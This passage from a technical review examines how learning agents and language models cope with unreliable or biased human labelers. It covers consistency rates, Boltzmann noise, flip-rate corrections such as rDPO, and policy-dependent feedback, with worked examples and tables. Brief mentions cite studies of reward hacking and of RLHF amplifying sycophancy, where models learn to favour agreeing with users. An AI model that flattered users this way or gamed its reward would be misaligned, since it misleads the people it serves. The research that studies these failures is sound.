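Suppose an action has seven "right" labels and three "wrong" ones, and no other action in the state has labels. If the agent's experience gives the action a 0.9 probability of being optimal, the first estimate of C is 0.66. The next round raises that probability to 0.99 and C to 0.70. If the agent instead starts with a probability of 0.1, the first estimate of C is 0.34 and the next is 0.30. The same labels make the labeler look fairly reliable or mostly wrong, depending on the agent's initial belief. The agent can resolve the ambiguity between C and 1 − C only once it has learned enough from rewards.

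The method then averages the estimates over the actions the agent takes, giving more weight to estimates from states with more labels and larger Q-values. It uses Q-values because they start near zero and grow as the agent learns. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the Q-values is a rough measure of how much the agent knows, and it works only if the values start near zero.

They tested the method in Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency rates ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer commented on about a fifth of the actions. All eight estimates converged to the true values, and the agent did better than both an agent that learned from rewards alone and one that assumed a consistency rate of 0.8 for every trainer.

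In tests with one trainer at a time, the agent learned faster the further C was from 0.5. A trainer with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8, as the formula for the weight of a label predicts. When the agent instead assumed a fixed C of 0.8, its score dropped severely if that value was wrong. For example, if a trainer's true C is 0.2, an optimal action has a net count of −6 on average after ten labels, so the agent multiplies that action's odds by 4⁻⁶, or about 1/4,000.

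The simulated trainers erred at the same rate in every state, as the method assumes. If a person erred mainly when the best actions were nearly equally good, there would be no single C for the estimates to converge to. The person's average consistency would depend on which states the agent visited, and could change as the agent's play improved.

### What choices cannot reveal about β

Choices alone cannot fix the scale of β, because halving β and doubling every value gap leaves each probability unchanged:

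σ((β/2) × 2g) = σ(βg)

Reversing the signs of both β and g also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, since (−β) × (−g) = βg. A person with a β of −0.5 who wants Pac-Man to win has the same choice probabilities as a person with a β of 0.5 who wants him to meet the ghost, so we can't tell which of them is answering by collecting more data.

For a single labeler, setting β to 1 is therefore only a choice of units for the reward. To estimate β, an experimenter needs a reward whose size is already known, such as money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner who offers payments along with the options. If adding 2 euros to one option raises the probability of choosing it from 50% to 73%, the log-odds have risen by 1, so β is 0.5 per euro.

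One can also fix the utility scale by convention, for instance by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. β then describes a person's errors relative to that range. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) estimates a person's utility function together with the size of their Gumbel errors, which has a definite meaning once the scale is fixed.

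A β estimated on one task may not apply to another, since someone who chooses carefully between payments may be careless when judging essays. If a person has systematic biases, calibration still produces a β, but it mixes the effect of those biases with random error.

### Several labelers who share a reward

If several labelers want the same thing, their βs can be compared from their choices. If one prefers A to B 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, their log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the second has about twice the β of the first, however much A and B differ in value. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate the options' values and the ratios between labelers' βs together, without calibration questions. In tests where agents learned from advice about actions, the method did better than one that assumed equal βs.

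Assuming equal βs distorts the estimated rewards when labelers answer different questions. If the first labeler in the example compares one pair and the second compares a different pair whose gap is the same size, a learner that gives both a β of 1 will estimate the second gap to be twice as large. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by assuming that every teacher's β is known in advance.

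Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust, gives each labeler a signed trust parameter α, which corresponds to β, and learns it together with a neural network that predicts rewards. They prove that the ratios can be estimated if the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through other options, and the labelers are likewise connected by pairs that two labelers have both judged and whose options differ in value. Without such pairs, there is no way to relate one labeler's scale to another's.

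Even under these conditions, the rewards are identifiable only up to an added constant and a multiplier, with the trust parameters divided by the same multiplier. TriTrust sets the largest trust to 1 or −1, which leaves only the sign undetermined. With the wrong sign, the agent would pursue the opposite of what most labelers wanted.

To choose the sign, TriTrust starts with equal trust in all labelers and all rewards at zero. The first update is then effectively a vote, so the method works if reliable labelers outnumber those who reverse their answers. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated labelers whose β was 1, 0 or −1. The table shows how often training found the correct sign in 200 runs, both from this starting point and from large random reward differences.

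| Labelers | Starting from zero | Starting from large random differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Another experiment covered all 66 mixtures of ten labelers. Starting from zero, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable labelers outnumbered reversed ones, and close to half the time when the numbers were equal. With a random start, it succeeded only about 57% of the time even with a reliable majority.

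A reversed labeler was often more useful than a random one, as in Yamagata and colleagues' Pac-Man tests. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, the agent scored 263 with two reliable and three random labelers, and 533 when a reversed labeler replaced one of the random ones. The benefit depends on the labeler being consistently wrong, and TriTrust mostly gave little weight to labelers who reversed only some of their answers.

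In these robot tasks, no two labelers judged the same pair, so the identifiability theorem doesn't apply. Instead, the shared reward network connects their answers, because training it on one labeler's comparisons also changes its predictions for another's. How well this works depends on the network and the data.

### Two formulas for an unreliable labeler

Hosseini and colleagues compare two ways of giving each labeler a reliability parameter. With g now measured in units where an ordinary reliable labeler has a β of 1, the formulas for preferring the better option are

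P = qσ(g) + (1 − q)σ(−g)

P = σ(αg)

The first is the earlier formula for reversed answers, with a separate flip rate ε = 1 − q for each labeler. Crowd-BT uses this formula, which combines a constant chance of error with the Boltzmann model's extra errors on close pairs. The second changes how sensitive the labeler is to the gap.

The table compares a q of 0.9 with an α of 0.776, which gives the same accuracy at a gap of 1.

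| Gap g | Reverses 10% of answers (q = 0.9) | Less sensitive to the gap (α = 0.776) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.520 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

On close pairs, the formulas are almost indistinguishable. Obvious pairs separate them, since the first labeler still gets one in ten wrong.

In one of the robot tasks, TriTrust reached a score of about 950, while a version with the reversal formula levelled off at about 850 and became unstable late in training. Both formulas can represent the three simulated types exactly, with q equal to 1, 1/2 or 0, so the difference must come from how easily each version trains and doesn't show which formula describes people better.

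*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the formulas on answers from real people. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made about 12,000 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. The ages of the people pictured and the passages' standard reading levels provide the correct order. The paper's EM method estimates a β for each worker and fixes the scale of the rewards after every round.

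| Method | Faces in correct order | Passages in correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all workers alike | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT, a q for each worker | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues, a β for each worker | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Each formula gives the more accurate ranking once, by less than half a percentage point. Ranking accuracy is a weak test of a noise model because very different error curves can produce the same order. The ages could support a better test, since they would show how workers' accuracy changes with the age gap, but Shejole and colleagues use them only to score the final ranking. The face dataset is also limited for this purpose because its creators had removed workers who did badly on pairs with large age differences, and those workers are the most likely to have a high lapse rate.

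### Reliability estimates in language-model training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reversal formula to train language models directly. The expectation step calculates the probability that each label is correct from the current estimate of the labeler's q and the model's own prediction. If q is 0.9 and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.1, the label is correct with probability 0.5. The maximisation step trains the model with these probabilities as weights and sets each labeler's q to the average probability that their labels are correct.

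Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, provided that the language model already predicts the true preference probabilities and those probabilities aren't all one half. This condition is demanding because training is supposed to find those probabilities. If the model starts with badly wrong preferences, the method can mark good labels as errors. In a test with artificially reversed labels, the estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities, but the formula assumes errors of this kind.

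They also trained models on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges how often a system's answers beat reference answers. Estimating reliability raised one model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and another's from 28.8% to 31.8%.

The results depend on the starting value more than the theorem suggests. On another dataset, which doesn't identify its annotators, Cao and colleagues used the same q for all labels. A starting value of 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, while values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. All four beat ordinary DPO, which had a win rate of 28.5%. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from trusting labels less in general, and better benchmark scores are only indirect evidence that the estimated reliabilities are right.

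Most methods of this kind need several labels per question or a model that already predicts preferences well. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a different way to judge how careful users are when they compare two answers during an ordinary chat. The answers come from two language models of unequal quality, so a careful user should favour the better model more often than a careless one does.

### Telling the noise models apart

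An experimenter who knows the value gaps can compare the models directly by measuring accuracy at several gaps. Suppose a labeler answers many questions at each of three gaps. The table shows the expected accuracy under three noise models, with β set to 0.5 per point.

| Gap in points | Fixed C of 0.8 | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 61% |
| 4 | 80% | 88% | 84% |
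| 20 | 80% | 99.995% | 95% |

Accuracy at a single gap can't distinguish the two noise models, because a suitable consistency rate C or rationality coefficient β fits any accuracy between one half and one. Two gaps are enough to estimate β and λ, and a third can be used to check the fit. The comparisons should include both near-ties and obvious pairs.

Fitting β and λ together is important. If the labeler in the last column answers equally many questions at each gap, the best-fitting pure Boltzmann model has a β of about 0.20 instead of 0.5. The 5% error rate on obvious pairs lowers the estimate that far, and the model then predicts an accuracy of only 69% at the middle gap, where the labeler is right 84% of the time.

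Repeating the questions at each gap also helps detect systematic bias. For a Boltzmann labeler, agreement between two independent answers to the same question rises from 50% at a βg of 0.1 to 61% at 1 and 91% at 3, while for a labeler with a fixed C of 0.8 it stays at 68%. If labelers agree with themselves far more often than expected from their accuracy, they are repeating the same errors, which neither model describes.

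The gaps in value have to come from something other than the labels being tested, such as known rewards, payments or physical measurements. A reward model trained on the same labels with a Bradley–Terry loss assigns a small gap to options that labelers often disagree about, so plotting accuracy against its predicted gaps tends to produce a rising curve even if the labelers' errors were unrelated to value.

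When no independent measure exists, comparisons along a chain can still help. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B in 75.4% of comparisons, and B to C equally often. A pure Boltzmann model then predicts that the labeler prefers A to C 90.4% of the time. With a lapse rate of 0.2, the predicted rate is 86.2%. Detecting this difference with reasonable confidence takes about 460 answers for each of the three pairs. Even then, a labeler who never lapses could produce the same numbers if their errors follow a slightly different curve.

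## Tests with simulated labelers who err at random

A simulated labeler is a program that is given the right answers and gets some of the labels wrong according to a formula the experimenter chooses. The experimenter can then measure how much that kind of error worsens a learner's performance and how much of that performance a correction restores. Such tests can't show whether people err in this way, because the formula is an assumption of the test. They also favour learners that assume the same formula.

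### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in 2013. They used Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid, which a frog has to cross without meeting a car or jumping into the water. After each move, the teacher gave a label with probability L, and the label was correct with probability C. Advise used the true value of C.

The rival methods turn labels into numbers. Reward shaping adds these numbers to the game's rewards, while action biasing adds them to the agent's value estimates only when the agent picks a move. Control sharing makes the agent play the best-labelled move some of the time and follow its own policy otherwise. Each agent played 300 episodes, and each learning curve is an average of 500 runs.

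The table compares Advise with action biasing, the best of the other methods overall. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than an agent without labels, and 1 is the highest possible score.

| Labels | Advise, Pac-Man | Action biasing, Pac-Man | Advise, Frogger | Action biasing, Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (L = 1, C = 1) | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Rare (L = 0.1, C = 1) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
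| Unreliable (L = 1, C = 0.55) | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The headings in the paper's table swap the values of L and C for the rare and unreliable conditions. This report uses the values in the paper's text. The scores are consistent with those values, since labels that are always correct would be unlikely to lower the scores so much.

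At a C of 0.55, Advise gives each label very little weight, so the agent does about as well as it would without labels. Methods that give the labels more weight can do far worse. For example, control sharing scored −2.87 in Pac-Man under this condition.

Action biasing beat Advise in the moderate Pac-Man condition. Griffith and colleagues say that action biasing gives labels too much influence, but that labels were frequent enough here for the extra push towards the goal to help. Another likely reason is that the agent tends to rely too heavily on its own experience, which extra weight on the labels can partly offset.

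The comparison somewhat favored Advise, which received the true C in every condition, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the rivals for perfect labels and kept those settings throughout. But a further test showed that the rivals' settings also need to suit the reliability of the labels. In Pac-Man, action biasing with a bonus of 1,000 points per label did better than learning without labels when C was 0.8, and much worse when C was 0.55. The settings need to suit the size of the game too. In a 6 × 6 version of Frogger with moderate labels, the rivals gained almost nothing from the labels with their old settings, while Advise still benefited.

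### Assuming the wrong consistency rate

Since a real labeler's C is unknown, Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. The teacher labeled half of all moves and had a true C of 0.8, while the agent assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. Assuming 0.55 made the labels nearly useless, because the agent then gave each one about a seventh of the correct weight. In both games, the agent learned faster when it assumed 1.0 than when it assumed the correct value.

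Griffith and colleagues therefore recommend the closest overestimate of C, though they warn that overestimating can lead to a worse final policy when labels are rare. For example, an agent that assumes a C of 1 follows whichever move has the highest net label count and uses its own experience only to break ties. If the teacher mistakenly approves a bad move before labeling any others, the agent will keep making that move until new labels cancel the mistake, which takes 1.7 more labels on average when the true C is 0.8. That is about 3 visits to the state if the teacher labels half of all moves, but about 17 if the teacher labels a tenth.

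The evidence for this advice comes from a single true C, a single labelling frequency and two small games. The advice also depends on the true C being above one half. If the labeler is usually wrong, a higher assumed C makes the agent follow the wrong labels more closely. Yamagata and colleagues later avoided having to choose a value for C by estimating it during learning.

### Scripted teachers for comparisons

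*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for agents that learn from preferences. It simulates errors in comparisons with scripted teachers that depart from perfect answers in different ways. One teacher errs more often when the two options are close, and another errs at a constant rate. Others skip questions, declare ties or judge short-sightedly. The benchmark measures both how well a learning method performs and how well it copes with these teachers.

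*RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, defines some of these teachers. The "mistake" teacher prefers the clip with the larger total reward, then reverses its answer with probability ε. The "equal" teacher never errs at random but calls a tie when the difference in reward falls below a threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the agent's current average reward for a clip of that length. If the agent earns 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps and the clips last 50 steps, the threshold is 2.5 points, and it rises to 4.5 once the agent earns 900. As the agent improves, the teacher can therefore call a tie between two clips that it would have ranked earlier.

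Determining which kind of error does more damage is harder, because the mistake teacher's error rate is fixed in advance, while a value-dependent teacher's error rate depends on the pairs it labels. A fair comparison needs both teachers to have the same overall error rate.

Even then, the errors can lead to very different losses. Suppose a third of all pairs have a gap of 1 point, a third a gap of 4 and a third a gap of 20. A Boltzmann labeler with a β of 0.5 per point is wrong on 16.6% of them. An agent that takes the option this labeler prefers loses 0.29 points per choice on average. With a labeler who is wrong 16.6% of the time at every gap, the agent loses 1.38 points, almost five times as much, because that labeler makes many more mistakes on the 20-point pairs.

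### Uniform and gap-dependent noise

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* tests a variant of DPO under both kinds of noise. DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons. In this variant, the labeler also sees two existing preferences and says which is stronger, and training then aims for a wider gap on the stronger one. The correct labels in the tests came from numerical ratings of the answers.

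In one test, the experimenters reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of these labels at random, and the trained model's win rate against ordinary DPO fell as they reversed more labels. In the other test, the chance of an error followed the Boltzmann model, with a temperature (the inverse of β) between 1 and 16. The win rate of the version that pairs preferences at random rose from 56% to 59%. The paper concludes that the method is robust to this kind of noise.

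That conclusion is too strong. The same version won 62% of the time with clean labels, so noise at a temperature of 1 seems to have lowered its win rate by several points. The contrast between the two tests is also hard to interpret. At a temperature of 16, a labeler comparing two preferences whose strengths differ by 2 points is right only 53% of the time. Ratings run from 1 to 10, so even the largest possible difference gives an accuracy of just 64%. Most labels are then close to coin tosses, much as they are when half of them are reversed at random, so differences in which labels were wrong can hardly explain why the win rate would fall in one case and rise in the other.

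The method is also partly protected against labeling errors, because a reversed label only swaps which of two preferences counts as stronger. The model still learns the correct direction of both preferences. Reversing the preferences themselves would be a harder test.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds noise to the preferences themselves. It starts from a flawed reward function written by a person and learns a correction from comparisons. In a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 made no difference, while doubling it reduced performance. The first result is unsurprising, since a labeler who is right about a pair 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 is still right 88% of the time at 1.1. Doubling the temperature may also do harm by making gaps in reward look half as large as they are. A learner that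 starts from scratch could account for this by halving all its rewards, but here the original reward function keeps its scale, so the correction may be too small.

A large amount of Boltzmann noise does not necessarily change how learning improves with more data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as the source of true values and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of many answers and scored its choice with the large one. Sampling the labels from a Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of them, so many pairs must have been near-ties. With or without this noise, the improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with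 noisy ones. These percentages measure only how well the curve's shape fits the results, and noise could lower the whole curve without changing its shape.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a fixed share of comparisons is reversed, ordinary DPO underestimates the gaps. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that if A wins a share q of the recorded comparisons with B, DPO moves the gap towards ln(q/(1 − q)), in units of 1/β. Suppose A would win 90% of comparisons if none were reversed, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20. If 20% are reversed, A wins only 74%, and DPO fits a gap of 1.05.

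Robust DPO, or rDPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), corrects the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Let g be the model's current estimate of the gap in favour of the recorded winner, again in units of 1/β. DPO's loss for that comparison is ℓ(g) = −ln σ(g), and the loss for the opposite answer would be ℓ(−g). The corrected loss is

((1 − ε) × ℓ(g) − ε × ℓ(−g)) / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, take a comparison whose unflipped answer would have the loss ℓ(g).

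1. With probability 1 − ε the label is intact, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g).
2. With probability ε the label is reversed, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−g) − εℓ(g).
3. In the average of the two, the ℓ(−g) terms cancel, and ℓ(g) is left with the factor (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε.
4. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(g), the loss without flips.

A simpler remedy, label smoothing, treats each recorded answer as correct with probability 1 − ε. It uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g), with a plus sign where rDPO has a minus. This makes the model less confident but moves the estimate further from the true value, because it has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. The table continues the example, in which the correct gap is 2.20 and the true flip rate is 0.2.

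| Method | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 | 0.59 |
| rDPO with ε = 0.1 | 1.39 |
| rDPO with ε = 0.2 | 2.20 |
| rDPO with ε = 0.3 | infinite |

In the last row, the assumed flip rate is too high. If 30% of labels were reversed, A could win at most 70% of the recorded comparisons, but it wins 74%. No finite gap can produce that rate, so training keeps widening the gap.

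The designer has to supply ε because the win rate alone does not determine it. A win rate of 74% fits a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 0.2, 80% with a flip rate of 0.1, or 74% with no flips. The correction also makes individual labels more influential. At an ε of 0.4, rDPO multiplies the loss for the recorded answer by 3 and subtracts twice the loss for the opposite one. The errors cancel only over many comparisons. For a single comparison, the corrected loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap grows.

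*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to know ε by using a loss for which ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) always equals a constant K. With a flip rate of ε, the average loss is then (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εK, which has its minimum in the same place for every ε below one half. However, training with such a loss recovers only the order of the options. Whether A wins 60% or 95% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the gap in A's favour is as wide as possible.

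Nishimori and colleagues also prove that errors in only one direction, such as reversals that occur only when the second answer is better, are equivalent to a lower flip rate in both directions. This holds if the order of the answers is random. But they also apply it to an annotator who always prefers one model's answers to another's. It fails there because the errors depend on the style of the answers, so a learner will learn that people value that style.

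### Flips on top of Boltzmann errors

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested several of these corrections on simulated labelers who make both kinds of error. Each option had 10 or 50 numerical features, and its value was their weighted sum. The researchers drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model and then reversed a share of them at random.

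Their own method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that its label was not flipped. At a weight of 1/2 the comparison has no influence, and at 0 the method treats its label as reversed. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then lowers the weight of comparisons whose labels strongly conflict with the model's preferences, retrains, and repeats. Comparisons whose labels match those preferences keep full weight.

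The table shows the error in the estimated feature weights, relative to the size of the true weights. "Flip likelihood" is a 1988 method by the statistician John Copas that includes a fixed flip rate in the probability of each label, as in the earlier formula for reversed answers.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
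| Label smoothing | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| Reliability weights | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

With no flips, rDPO's error was almost three times that of DPO, while the reliability weights added very little error. rDPO is the same as DPO when ε is 0, so the extra error comes from assuming flips that did not happen. Once 10% of labels were flipped, rDPO was clearly better than DPO. The settings for all the methods were chosen using a set of clean labels, which a designer working with real people would rarely have.

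The errors in the table are mostly in the scale of the estimated weights. Under random flips, every method was about equally accurate on the direction of the weights, which determines how the model ranks options. Reversing a fixed share of the answers, as long as it is less than half, makes every preference look weaker but doesn't change which option the majority prefers. These corrections therefore help a lot when a designer needs to know how much better one option is than another, but little when a ranking is enough.

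Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on detecting reversed labels. Even if we know the true gap, and a label is equally likely to be reversed or intact, our best guess about which it is will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(βg)), where g is the size of the gap. This is also a Boltzmann labeler's error rate, and it falls as the gap grows, so a reversed label is easy to spot when the gap is large but looks like an ordinary close call when the gap is small. When Luo and colleagues reversed only labels with a βg of at least 3.5, their method flagged 95% of the reversed labels and fewer than 1% of the intact ones.

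They then trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons and reversed up to 30% of the labels. The table gives each method's win rate, measured with a reward model, against DPO trained on the original labels. Label smoothing and rDPO used the true flip rate. PLC-DPO is another recent method that corrects individual comparisons.

| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
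| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The reliability weights beat DPO trained on the original labels even when no labels were reversed, with a win rate of 52.8%. The original labels may already have contained errors, or giving less weight to comparisons whose labels conflict with the model's predictions may help for some other reason. Finding the reversed labels can explain only part of the gain, since the method flagged 30% of them, along with more than 10% of the intact ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, although it spread its corrections evenly over reversed and intact labels.

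## Systematically biased labelers: theorems and simulations

Under both noise models, a learner becomes more confident in a wrong answer each time a labeler repeats the mistake. With a fixed consistency rate C of 0.8, ten approvals of a wrong move give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, that the move is optimal. In the Boltzmann model, if βg is known to be 1 and the learner has to infer which move is better, ten mistaken preferences for left over right give odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one, in favour of left.

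A learner can account for systematic bias by allowing for fixed misconceptions. Suppose it assumes that the labeler is wrong about 5% of actions and also reports the opposite of what they believe 20% of the time. Ten approvals then give odds of only 19 to 1 that the action is good, and a hundred would give no more, because repeated approvals can't rule out a misconception.

Asking more people helps only if their mistakes differ. If the errors of any two labelers have a correlation of 0.2, the average of ten labels is as reliable as that of 3.6 independent ones, and adding more labelers can never make the average more reliable than that of five independent ones. *JABER* (2026), a method for combining human labels with those of AI judges, cites evidence that the errors of language-model judges are substantially correlated. When judges agree, the method therefore allows for the possibility that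 they share a bias as well as the possibility that the label is correct. Working conditions can also cause correlated errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a person's state during a labeling session might distort their answers.

### Reversals, blind spots and different rules

Biased labelers are easiest to correct when they reverse most answers on every kind of question. Setting C below one half or β below zero describes such a labeler exactly, but the learner still has to find the right sign. TriTrust does this by assuming the majority is right.

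A labeler with a blind spot is harder to handle, because the difficulty is knowing where the blind spot is. Suppose someone is right 90% of the time in nine tenths of the states and only 10% of the time in the rest, perhaps because they misunderstand how the ghost moves. Their average consistency is 0.82. In a blind-spot state, ten labels on the optimal move will typically be one "right" and nine "wrong". An agent that assumes a C of 0.82 everywhere concludes from these labels, at odds of about 185,000 to one, that the move is not optimal. With the correct C of 0.1 for that state, the same labels would be overwhelming evidence that the move is optimal.

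*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses language-model training in which labelers favour answers that agree with the view in the prompt. Including prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't cancel this bias, because labelers favour agreement whichever side the prompt takes, and the reward model can learn to reward agreement. If labelers mainly reward agreement with their own views, the paper predicts that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

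Other labelers consistently follow a rule that has little to do with which action is optimal, such as approving any improvement or whichever action brings reward soonest. The share of their labels that is correct then depends on what the agent has been doing, so C has no stable value to estimate.

### Feedback that changes as the agent learns

The animal trainer in the reviewer's objection to Advise is such a labeler. The trainer rewards the rat first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such labels still guide exploration while the agent learns from the environment's rewards.

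The reply is correct about the first step. Approaching the chain is the right move for a rat far from it, and the later silence is harmless because Advise ignores silence. The second step is more of a problem, because touching and pulling are rival actions in the same place. If touching has ten net approvals at C = 0.8 and pulling has none, the agent's own experience must favour pulling by a million to one before the two become equally likely. Meanwhile, the agent almost never pulls, so it gains little experience of pulling.

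The reply therefore holds if the environment's rewards reflect the real goal, the agent keeps trying actions that the labels disfavour, and either the misleading labels are few or the trainer later cancels them. An agent that learns only from labels has no rewards from which to correct its mistakes.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether ordinary people also adjust their feedback to the learner. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Participants were told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. They rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which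 avoids the green squares but is longer than necessary. The table shows the ratings for the first step of that round, which was identical for everyone.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a mediocre step from a bad dog and punish the same step from a better one. The ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

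MacGlashan and colleagues explain the pattern with the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state. A Pac-Man agent might play well everywhere except in the state from the earlier example, where it always steps into the ghost. If we value each move as though good play followed it, moving left in that state is worth 1,008 points more than stepping into the ghost. Once the agent has learned to go right, moving left is worth 2 points less than what it now does. A labeler who judges by advantage would therefore praise moving left at first and punish it later. They would also stop praising moving right, whose advantage falls to zero as it becomes routine.

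The experiment only partly supports this explanation. An alright dog that behaves as usual has an advantage of zero, but participants gave it the lowest ratings. They seem to have expected improvement, or to have judged each dog against both its past behaviour and a fixed standard.

Either way, the results are a problem for a method that counts labels. If moving left receives ten approvals early in training and ten disapprovals later, its net count is zero, the same as if nobody had given feedback on it. MacGlashan and colleagues list Griffith and colleagues' method among those that wrongly assume feedback is independent of the agent's policy. Jeon and colleagues' formula, which compares behaviour with what the person expected, could account for this change in feedback if the learner kept track of those expectations.

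MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats each rating as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the agent's policy accordingly. They prove that it converges to a local optimum when the ratings equal the advantages. One of them used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an older method that treats ratings as examples of a fixed reward function, learned only the three that did not require combining simpler skills. The trainer deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, so the test shows that COACH can learn from such feedback, but not how often people give it.

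### How wrong the assumed model can be

No model will describe a labeler perfectly, so we need to know which modeling errors a learner can tolerate. Most of the theory concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner watches someone act and infers the rewards they are pursuing. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask when a learner with the wrong model of the person will still infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

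If the learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, they prove that this happens exactly when the person's behaviour meets two conditions in every state:

1. Every action has a positive probability.
2. The most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones.

Any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of some set of values, so the learner can always find values that fit the person's choices. It estimates each action's value as ln(probability)/β plus a constant, and therefore ranks the actions by how often the person takes them. If the person takes the optimal actions most often, the learner identifies them correctly, even if it badly misjudges the differences in value between actions.

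If a person takes an optimal action with a fixed probability C, whether they meet the conditions depends on how they divide their choices among the optimal actions and among the suboptimal ones. The table gives examples for a state with four actions.

| Optimal actions | C | How the person divides their choices | Conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | Each wrong action 0.067 | Yes |
| One | 0.3 | Each wrong action 0.233 | Yes |
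| One | 0.3 | One wrong action 0.4, the others 0.15 each | No |
| One | 0.2 | Each wrong action 0.267 | No |
| Two | 0.8 | Optimal actions 0.4 each, wrong ones 0.1 each | Yes |
| Two | 0.8 | Optimal actions 0.5 and 0.3, wrong ones 0.1 each | No |

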